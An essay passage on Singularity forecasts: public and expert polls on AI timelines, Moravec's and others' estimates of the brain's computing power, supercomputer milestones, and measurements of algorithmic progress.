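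The record is less helpful for deciding what went wrong. Simon and Minsky worked with computers that had a tiny fraction of a modern phone's power, so their forecasts might have failed because the machines were too slow, because nobody knew how to program them, or both. We also can't infer how much later the right date is from a series of forecasts that came too early. The doubters have made mistakes as well. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Kurzweil listed tasks that computers were doing by then but that critics had once said they could not do (The New Atlantis, 2009).

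### The "intuitive linear view"

Kurzweil's explanation is that people expect the future to change at the pace they are used to, which he calls the "intuitive linear view". If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, someone who expects it to rise by 1 every year will predict 11 after ten years, when the true figure is 1,024. The two predictions agree in the first year, so the mistake is easy to miss.

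Psychologists have found that people underestimate exponential growth. In experiments reported in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the beginning of an exponentially growing series and asked them to estimate how it would continue. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

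The effect may also appear in opinions about AI. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 51 percent of Americans thought AI had developed faster than they expected (Çelebi, 2026). They may have expected steady progress and then seen it accelerate, but someone who had expected nothing from AI would give the same answer.

The software objection accepts the exponential trend in hardware but denies that software is improving in the same way. Linear thinking would explain why people underestimate a trend that really is exponential, so it is a good explanation for doubts about Kurzweil's hardware forecasts. But telling supporters of the software objection that they don't understand exponential growth assumes that software is improving exponentially, which is what they dispute. Shapiro made roughly this reply when he told Kurzweil that more data about the brain did not mean more understanding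 of it.

### Human specialness and the movement's image

Kurzweil also thought that many people reject the Singularity simply because they cannot believe it, which he called the criticism, or argument, from incredulity. According to The New Atlantis, he said in his 2009 talk that this argument was weak and had been wrong many times. He added that people dismiss an achievement as soon as they understand how it works, a habit known as the AI effect. The magazine's reporter thought these points were fair but complained that Kurzweil was answering common misconceptions and ignoring his strongest critics.

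Advocates sometimes suggest that people are protecting the idea that humans are special. This may have been true of the student who said there would always be something beyond computers, and of Thayer when he appealed to intuition. Survey answers give the idea only partial support. In YouGov's July 2026 survey, 37 percent of people said that AI was worse than humans at questions requiring creativity, and 25 percent said it was better. On complex reasoning, 33 percent chose AI and 28 percent chose humans. When asked to compare AI with themselves, more people said that AI was the better thinker than said it was worse, which would be surprising if pride in human intelligence were a strong and general influence. But these answers concern what AI can do now, and someone could admire today's systems while still believing that they will never fully match a person.

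The movement's resemblance to a religion has probably done more to put people off. The Popular Science columnist called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds" and said belief in it was a kind of faith. Shermer wrote in Scientific American that he becomes suspicious whenever a prophet says the greatest event in history will happen in the prophet's own lifetime. He thought the Singularity appeals to people because it gives them hope, including the hope of living forever.

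Kurzweil encouraged these comparisons. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe, called the Singularity humanity's "destiny", and, when a filmmaker asked whether God exists, answered "Not yet". He also made claims that critics could easily correct. In his letter to *Commentary*, he wrote that Google's Arabic translation system performed about as well as professional human translators. Shapiro replied that it scored about 0.52 on a scale where 1 was the statistical equivalent of a human translation.

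Shermer's explanation has the same weakness as Kurzweil's. A forecast that comforts the person making it deserves extra checking, but it may still be right, and the strength of the software objection doesn't depend on how Kurzweil writes. The image matters because few people can judge the technical arguments for themselves. Fisher and Severini cite several studies in which people without technical training understood AI poorly and relied on metaphors and the opinions of prominent people. They also quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the US Congress that people often treat human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy in public and policy conversations.

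Science fiction may also have contributed. The columnist in Popular Science noticed that stories about intelligent machines usually leave out how the machines became intelligent. In *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet just "got smart", and in Vinge's novella *True Names* an abandoned security program slowly grows into a mind while nobody is watching. People who know the idea from such stories have reason to feel that a step is missing. By 2026, however, chatbots had largely replaced this picture of AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what technology they first associated with AI, about three in ten mentioned chatbots and only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

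### When the public expects human-level AI

If these influences were strong, most people should expect human-level AI to come late or never. The polls do not show this consistently. Android Central gives results from a survey that YouGov carried out for Yahoo in October 2025, in which 1,770 US adults rated how likely several statements were:

- 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but "will never surpass human intelligence".
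- 64 percent thought it likely that AI "will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can".
- 63 percent thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it.

The 61 and 63 percent add up to 124, so at least 24 percent of respondents must have called both statements likely. It is hard to see how AI could escape human control through its intellect without surpassing human intelligence. Many people probably don't have a settled opinion and agree with whatever sounds reasonable. The 61 percent figure alone would suggest that most respondents doubt AI can surpass people, but the answers to the other statements suggest the opposite.

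Much of the American public seems to expect AI at or above human level soon, and to disapprove of it. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presents early results from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey of a nationally representative sample of US adults. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median respondent in 2023 expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. That year, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

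The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports similar poll results in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. In the poll, 49 percent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute incorrectly calls the first group a majority.

PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covers a survey of AI researchers whose forecast for human-level AI was 2047. The public's answer in AIMS implies 2028, nearly twenty years earlier, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the gap means little. People asked for a number of years may also name a small one without much thought.

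The best comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which puts the same questions to more than 300 AI experts, about 60 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public. Many of the public panelists had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research, but the institute weights their answers to represent the US population. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11 and sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

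The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. The institute published no corresponding date for the public in that report.

The question asked panelists to predict what other panelists would agree on, so these dates differ slightly from forecasts of the technology itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about the same panel, criticizes an earlier question of this kind. One commenter defended that question by pointing out that asking people about others' opinions can make them more willing to answer truthfully.

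All three groups did answer several other questions. One used a measure from METR, a research organization that tests how long a software task AI can complete. The length of a task is the number of hours a human expert would need to do it. Another question used a scale of technological importance where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 means one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The question about very small companies comes from a separate survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

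| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's importance by 2040 on the technological scale (average) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion (median) | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
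| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Compared with the other groups, the public expected slower progress on software tasks and a smaller effect on society, and it changed its opinion less. Among people who rated AI's importance in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the public's average rose by 0.07, the experts' by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. But the public gave the earliest date for the tiny companies, so non-specialists do not always expect AI to develop more slowly than specialists do.

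The answers on software tasks also offer a rough check on the linear view. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours. Extending that growth in a straight line gives eight hours in spring 2029, while steady doubling at that pace gives eight hours at about the end of 2027. The public said 2037, so it expected progress to slow sharply, which linear thinking alone would not explain. The superforecasters' date is close to a straight line through their own figures, and the experts' date is later than a straight line through theirs. The medians come from separate questions, so they may not reflect how any one person reasoned. An early version of Anthropic's model Mythos passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed, when METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for it on May 8.

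None of these poll questions asks about hardware and software separately. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest when it asked its panelists what would enable or block artificial general intelligence by 2040. YouGov has asked roughly a thousand US adults twice a year since 2021 which statement about robots they most agree with. One choice, as worded in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), is that robots "will never be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans". People could choose it because they think nobody can write the program, because they agree with Gelernter that thought needs a body, or because they believe that only humans have minds. To find out how many people hold the software objection, a pollster would have to ask separately whether computers will match the brain's computing power and whether anyone will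 find the program to run on them.

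## The first reply: AI has been waiting for computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought AI was held back by slow computers, whereas critics such as McCarthy thought it lacked ideas. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), which came up in Grobstein's class, argued that AI programs improve about as quickly as researchers' computers do, and that those computers had hardly become faster for thirty years. If Moravec was right, faster hardware would let researchers find the missing program by trial and error, as they had found programs for reading text and steering robots.

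This reply depends on how much computing power a program as capable as the brain would need, and on whether progress in AI has followed the speed of computers.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood its function better than that of most brain tissue, and robotics researchers had already written programs that did a similar job. His calculation has four steps:

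1. About a million nerve fibers run from the retina into the brain. Each carries a signal about one small patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement there.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
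4. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimeters, roughly 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

The last step assumes that brain tissue does about as much useful computation per cubic centimeter as the retina does. The estimate also assumes very efficient programs. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second allow only 1,000 per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed instead that programs would reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons. Researchers had such programs for detecting edges but not for most of what the brain does, so his hardware estimate depended partly on software that had not been written.

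He estimated memory separately. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for every MIPS, about the same ratio as in most computers of the time.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. Deep Blue's special chips therefore did the work of an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than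 Moravec thought, he could have explained the close match by assuming that Kasparov applied a three-thousandth of it, so the match hardly tests the estimate.

His figure had already changed twice. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. In the mid-1980s he worked from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10<sup>13</sup>. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the requirement rose tenfold and his target price fell from $10,000 to $1,000. His date still stayed at about 2030, because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

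### Why the estimates differ

Several readers, including the economist Robin Hanson (1998) and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, debated the paper with Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. The retina is a highly optimized, repetitive structure that has to be nearly flat, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and may compute more in the same space.

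Sandberg also preferred to compare numbers of neurons. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too low. But multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is lower than Moravec's figure.

Sandberg's second estimate is higher. He divided the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons each and rounded the result to 10<sup>8</sup> columns. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10<sup>14</sup> connections. If each connection carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, a computer would need 10<sup>16</sup> instructions a second, or 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS. That is a hundred times what Moravec proposed.

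Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can build two small neurons with the resources it needs for one large one. He admitted that the retina might be either more or less powerful than other tissue of the same size. He rejected counting signals because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

Working from function does have an advantage over counting parts. Paul Hughes, another reader, suggested that tiny protein tubes inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the computing requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from what the whole retina achieves, so his figure already included every mechanism that contributes to the result. This answers the objection for the retina, but for the rest of the brain the answer still depends on the assumption that Sandberg questioned.

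Kurzweil repeated the retina calculation in 2005 and added two others. One used a program that locates a sound by the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. The program needed 10<sup>11</sup> calculations a second, and the regions that do this job contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so he put the whole brain at around 10<sup>14</sup>. The other used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, and gave 10<sup>15</sup>. To be cautious, Kurzweil adopted 10<sup>16</sup>, which is ten to a hundred times higher than these two estimates. He thought a computer might have to model every connection in detail to copy a particular person's knowledge and personality, which would take about 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second.

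The most thorough estimate is in Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He relied mainly on counting signals. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he assumed that each receives a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. He allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, where the higher number covers some models of how synapses change during learning. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

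The assumed signal rate accounts for much of the gap between Sandberg's estimate and Moravec's. Sandberg assumed 100 signals a second along each connection, but Carlsmith really doubted that neurons fire that often on average. At one signal a second, Sandberg's method gives an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, the same as Moravec's. Sandberg could answer that each connection in his model joins whole columns of neurons, and that 100 neurons together send more signals than one.

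| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of the cortex | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Several brain regions, plus a margin | 10<sup>16</sup> |
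| Kurzweil, 2005 | Every connection, to copy one person | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals through synapses | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |

Counting parts can exaggerate the requirement. Carlsmith imagined someone applying the method to a V100, a chip for AI work, without knowing how it operates. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Allowing one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, but the chip performs only about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The method can also give too low a figure if important work happens inside the parts. Carlsmith considered one detailed model of a single neuron that would require about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s if applied to all 100 billion neurons. He gave little weight to estimates from the retina because, like Sandberg,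 he was unsure how far the rest of the brain resembles it.

His range covers a factor of 10,000, which is about 13 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the earliest and latest dates for affordable brain-scale hardware are about 27 years apart. Kurzweil worried less about errors in such estimates because he expected the doubling times to keep shrinking. He calculated that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity by only about eight years.

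Carlsmith also warned that his budgets are big enough only with the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec thought a lack of computing power explained AI's slow progress. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which on his scale is barely the brainpower of an insect.

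The field used progress in hardware to buy more and cheaper computers instead of faster ones, because funding was shrinking while the number of researchers grew. *Power and Presence*, Moravec's (1998) summary of a chapter of his book, puts the price of a typical AI computer at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Each of these machines was about as fast as the one before. By 1990 a $1,000 low-end personal computer could do 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on, faster chips made AI programs faster, and by 1998 a typical machine reached 500 MIPS.

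The abilities of robots seemed to grow with computing power. At 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, and at 10 MIPS it could follow a complicated gray patch, as a guided missile does. At 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and experimental vans had driven across the United States that way. Moravec expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a rough three-dimensional sense of its surroundings. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so it would have needed almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine from the long stall.

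Faster computers also changed how researchers wrote AI software. When common computers reached 10 MIPS, at the end of the 1980s, programs for reading printed text relied on features of letters that programmers had chosen by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs soon learned everything that way. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech-to-text program from Carnegie Mellon, learned its word patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Programmers still had to write these programs, but faster machines made learning from examples practical, which left the programmers less to work out themselves.

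Chess gave Moravec a rough comparison with the rest of AI. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so chess programmers had regular use of the most powerful machines while other AI researchers made do with 1 MIPS. In forty years their programs went from terrible play to beating the world champion, as the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Moravec also credited "a handful of good ideas", which programmers had picked out from many others by trial and error.

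This history supports Moravec's claim but does not separate the effect of faster machines from that of better methods. Researchers in the 1990s had thirty years of earlier work to draw on as well as more computing power. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the old programs on the new machines, but Moravec reported no such comparison.

### Fields that were short of knowledge

Hanson mainly objected to the choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting all improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they could see that the programs would need faster computers than were available. They worked instead on problems where they thought the difficulty was how much a program knew, and they blamed their slow progress on the huge amount of knowledge that people still had to enter. If they were right, faster chips would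 not have helped them much.

Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. Most of our intuition is unconscious, he wrote, and takes trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He thus conceded that a machine needs knowledge as well as speed. Hanson noticed this and asked whether Moravec agreed that acquiring the knowledge might not keep pace with improvements in hardware.

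Moravec never gave him a clear yes or no. He conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, other bottlenecks would appear, and that bigger systems would need much more experimenting and data gathering. But he still thought that, under the conditions of the time, "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". He hoped a large commercial robot industry would meet the other needs, since robots have to deal with the physical world directly and companies would profit from each small improvement.

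Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at a Polish university, was surprised by how much Moravec emphasized speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government AI program of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and in Duch's view not much had come of it. He listed problems that speed does not obviously solve, such as how to represent complicated knowledge, how to give a machine common sense, and whether it needs a body. He considered speed "just one necessary condition" and the right structure another.

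Moravec answered with a question: "Could a mouse achieve human intelligence?" A human brain is only about 1,000 times bigger than a mouse's, while the computers of the long stall had a hundred-millionth of the computing power he estimated for the human brain. This is a strong reason to think that no program could have made those machines as intelligent as people. McCarthy would have disagreed, but he had no such program. The comparison doesn't resolve Duch's objection, since he had already agreed that speed is necessary. Size alone does not produce human intelligence either, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's.

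A systems architect named Dan Clemmensen took the hardware argument further than Moravec did. He noted that Deep Blue got most of its power from 256 special chips, and guessed that reprogrammable chips costing about $20 each could do the same job. A good desktop computer with less than $6,000 of added hardware would then match Deep Blue, and could switch to tasks other than chess. In that case the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998, and AI was "'merely' a small matter of programming". Clemmensen meant this as support for Moravec's optimism about hardware, but someone who holds the software objection could accept all of it.

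### Ten researchers with supercomputers

Hanson also argued that if computing power really did determine how fast AI progressed, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most of the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. He asked whether Moravec would recommend this. Moravec first replied that the political fallout would probably cut the field's funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, even this would leave the field better off if the remaining money went to 1 percent of the researchers.

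Moravec then worked the idea through in a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. In year 1 a workstation provides 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing power halves every year. The number of researchers determines how soon each of them has a powerful enough machine:

| Researchers | Computing power for each, compared with a workstation | Year the machines are fast enough |
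|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 |

The model redistributes only the money for equipment. If the funder also spent the saved salaries on computers, each machine would be at most twice as powerful, which would gain no more than another year. So dismissing 99 percent of the field's researchers gains about six or seven years.

These are the years when the hardware is ready. For AI to arrive in year 14, the ten researchers would have to make every discovery that a thousand people would otherwise make in twenty years, and Moravec did not believe they could. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". In his model, finding the program is therefore a separate requirement. He expected a large field to meet it just as the hardware became available, but gave no reason why the two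 should happen in the same year.

Hanson replied that a complete model would need to include how many trials the discovery takes, what each one costs, and how faster machines and extra researchers affect the number of successful trials. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. Few would accept that plan, because much research has to happen in sequence, with people using the result of each failed attempt to decide what to try next. To the extent that this takes years on any computer, the pace of research depends on more than hardware.

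Moravec gave another argument that the search would be manageable. Evolution produced human intelligence in at most about 10<sup>18</sup> "survival experiments", counting all the failures, and engineers had already repeated much of that progress. The search is therefore finite, but 10<sup>18</sup> trials is far beyond any research program. His forecast depends on engineers choosing their trials much better than evolution did, which he expected partly because they could look at the brain for answers.

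### When the hardware arrived

Moravec made forecasts that we can now check. He wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and that their successors ten years later would be "more than powerful enough". He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

He was right about the supercomputers. In March 2005, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* announced that IBM's BlueGene/L, then half built, had performed 135.3 trillion floating-point operations per second, slightly more than 10<sup>14</sup>. By the autumn it had doubled in size. *November 2005* (2005), from TOP500's twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, listed it at 280.6 trillion and noted that no other machine had passed 100 trillion. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer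 List* reported that BlueGene/L ran nearly three times as fast as an average human brain, using Moravec's scale or one very like it.

Kurzweil was also right that supercomputers would reach his higher figure of 10<sup>16</sup> early in the 2010s. TOP500's *November 2011* (2011) lists Japan's K computer, the first machine to pass that mark, at 10.51 × 10<sup>15</sup>. An American machine, Summit, passed 10<sup>17</sup>, the top of Carlsmith's range, in 2018, and another, Frontier, passed 10<sup>18</sup> in May 2022.

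| Speed | Supercomputer | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | BlueGene/L, March 2005 | In October, Stanford's robot car Stanley won a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert. |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | K computer, November 2011 | In February, IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | Frontier, May 2022 | In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write essays and short programs but often made things up. |

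Cheap hardware took longer, as Moravec had expected. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 could perform about 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) operations a second and cost around $10,000. In October 2022, Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that cost $1,599 and could perform up to about 83 trillion operations a second. Its successor, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 for $1,999 and passed 100 trillion. A thousand dollars in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,800 in 2022, so Moravec's forecast of cheap brain-scale machines in the 2020s was accurate on speed.

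It was less accurate on memory. Moravec thought a machine would need 100 million megabytes to match the brain. The RTX 4090 has about 24,000, roughly 1/4,000 of that. The speeds aren't strictly comparable either. TOP500 measures how fast a machine solves a large set of equations with high-precision arithmetic, while the figures for graphics cards are theoretical peaks at lower precision. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, so the difference in precision matters less for AI than for engineering. The memory shortage matters more, because a program that doesn't fit in memory may run very slowly or not at all.

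One of Kurzweil's dates for cheap hardware was also wrong, although he had a century of prices to project from. He expected 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second for $1,000 by about 2020, but the card of January 2025 has only about a hundredth of that at twice the price. His ordinary projection had given 2025, but he brought the date forward by assuming that special-purpose chips would improve the price a thousandfold and that people would share the idle capacity of computers on the Internet.

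### Machines that ran other programs

On Moravec's estimate, a computer fast enough to match a brain has existed since 2005, but neither it nor the faster ones that followed thought like a person. When the K computer reached Kurzweil's figure in 2011, Allen and Greaves complained that no program could infer that a tightrope walker has good balance. Even on Carlsmith's highest plausible figure of 10<sup>17</sup>, the hardware has existed since 2018, yet the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 did not expect AI to meet the survey's demanding standard until 2050. Brain-scale hardware is plainly not sufficient for human-level AI, and the leading advocates had never denied this.

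Advocates can answer that nobody used these machines for AI. BlueGene/L helped maintain the American nuclear arsenal. In 2004 several supercomputers could already perform more than 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, but Moravec noted that they were not available for robotics. The self-navigating vehicles Seegrid was building that year carried computers that performed about 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second, which he compared to the brain of a guppy. Robotics researchers therefore had about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power he thought they needed.

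Moravec made this argument in advance. He predicted in 1998 that the first machines powerful enough to match a brain would be used for physics instead, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when there were millions of people to hire. He expected useful AI only when the machines became cheap. On that view, the wait properly began only when ordinary researchers could buy the hardware, which happened between about 2017, when the V100 came out, and 2025.

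Access also matters because researchers have to run hundreds of versions that fail in order to develop a program, and a few hours on somebody else's supercomputer would not be enough. Training requires even more computing power. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify one picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train.

But a well-funded project might have been able to obtain such machines. David Villa, another of Moravec's readers, asked in 1998 why nobody would spend twenty million dollars to prove that human-level AI was possible, when governments spent far more on testing theories in physics. Moravec answered that it would cost hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed it would pay off. By 2004, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that could perform more than 10<sup>13</sup>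 operations a second, for about six million dollars. An AI project with ten times that budget might have reached Moravec's figure for the brain.

Funders had little reason to pay for a supercomputer for AI research, partly because nobody could show them a program that would make good use of it. Moravec himself spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen approaches, but the processors exchanged data too slowly for his program, and he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. The missing software was therefore one reason AI researchers didn't have supercomputers, so their lack of supercomputers can't fully explain why the software was missing.

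By 2020, lack of access was no longer an explanation. That May, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors solely for OpenAI. If each was about as fast as a V100, the machine had a peak of around 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which is above the top of Carlsmith's range. AI improved remarkably over the next few years, as Moravec would have expected. His wider forecast could still come true, since he gave machines about half a century from 1998 to match people at everything, including movement and social skills.

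The dates can't show whether researchers spent the years before 2020 waiting for affordable machines, as Moravec thought, or finding methods without which those machines would have been useless. To find out, someone would have to run the methods of 2005 on the computers of 2020 and compare the results with those of newer methods on the same computers.

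## Does software improve at a measurable rate?

Moravec reported no tests of old AI programs on new machines, but researchers in other fields have compared old and new methods on equal hardware. They measure algorithmic progress, the reduction in computation needed to reach a fixed result. Advocates of the Singularity cite these measurements to dispute Lanier's claim that software does not keep up with chips.

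### Fewer steps to the same answer

One example in Kurzweil's 2005 book is the engineering problem of calculating the steady temperature throughout a solid block. A computer can divide the block into a grid of 262,144 cells, 64 along each side, and solve an equation that links each cell to its neighbors. Kurzweil reported, using figures from the computer scientist Jon Bentley, that better methods cut the number of operations for this class of equation by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985. Efficiency therefore improved by about 38 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years, not counting gains from faster machines.

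His other mathematical example is the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into pure tones. The direct method multiplies every sample by a number for every tone, so 1,024 samples take about a million multiplications. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that repeatedly splits the samples in half, transforms each small piece and combines the results. It needs about 5,000 multiplications for the same samples, roughly 200 times fewer.

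For N samples, the new method reduces the work by a factor of about 2N/log<sub>2</sub>N, which grows with N and is about 100,000 at a million samples. A single figure for the improvement would therefore be misleading without the problem size.

Kurzweil also had examples closer to AI. In 2002 the chess program Deep Fritz, running on eight personal computers, drew a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Kurzweil judged that it played as well as Deep Blue had in 1997 and credited better pattern-recognition algorithms. Deep Fritz examined a few million positions a second, compared with 200 million for Deep Blue, so by his account five years of better software made up for a machine well over ten times slower. The comparison is rough because each program played only a handful of games, and against a different champion.

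In speech recognition, Kurzweil compared two products:

| | 1985 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Time to train it on a user's voice | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

The later product could do things the earlier one couldn't, which is closer to what skeptics were asking for. But it also ran on a much faster computer. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil believed, it grew about 33,000-fold between 1985 and 2000. His comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software.

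### Forty-three million times faster

The most widely repeated figure comes from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's council of science advisers. Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin, told the council about a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. The model used linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its machines and materials. The Kurzweil Library's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) repeated the figure for Kurzweil's readers.

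The arithmetic is right, since 82 years is about 43 million minutes. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms. Because the two factors multiply, his split implies that the 1988 program would have taken about a month on the 2003 computer, and the 2003 program about 17 hours on the 1988 computer.

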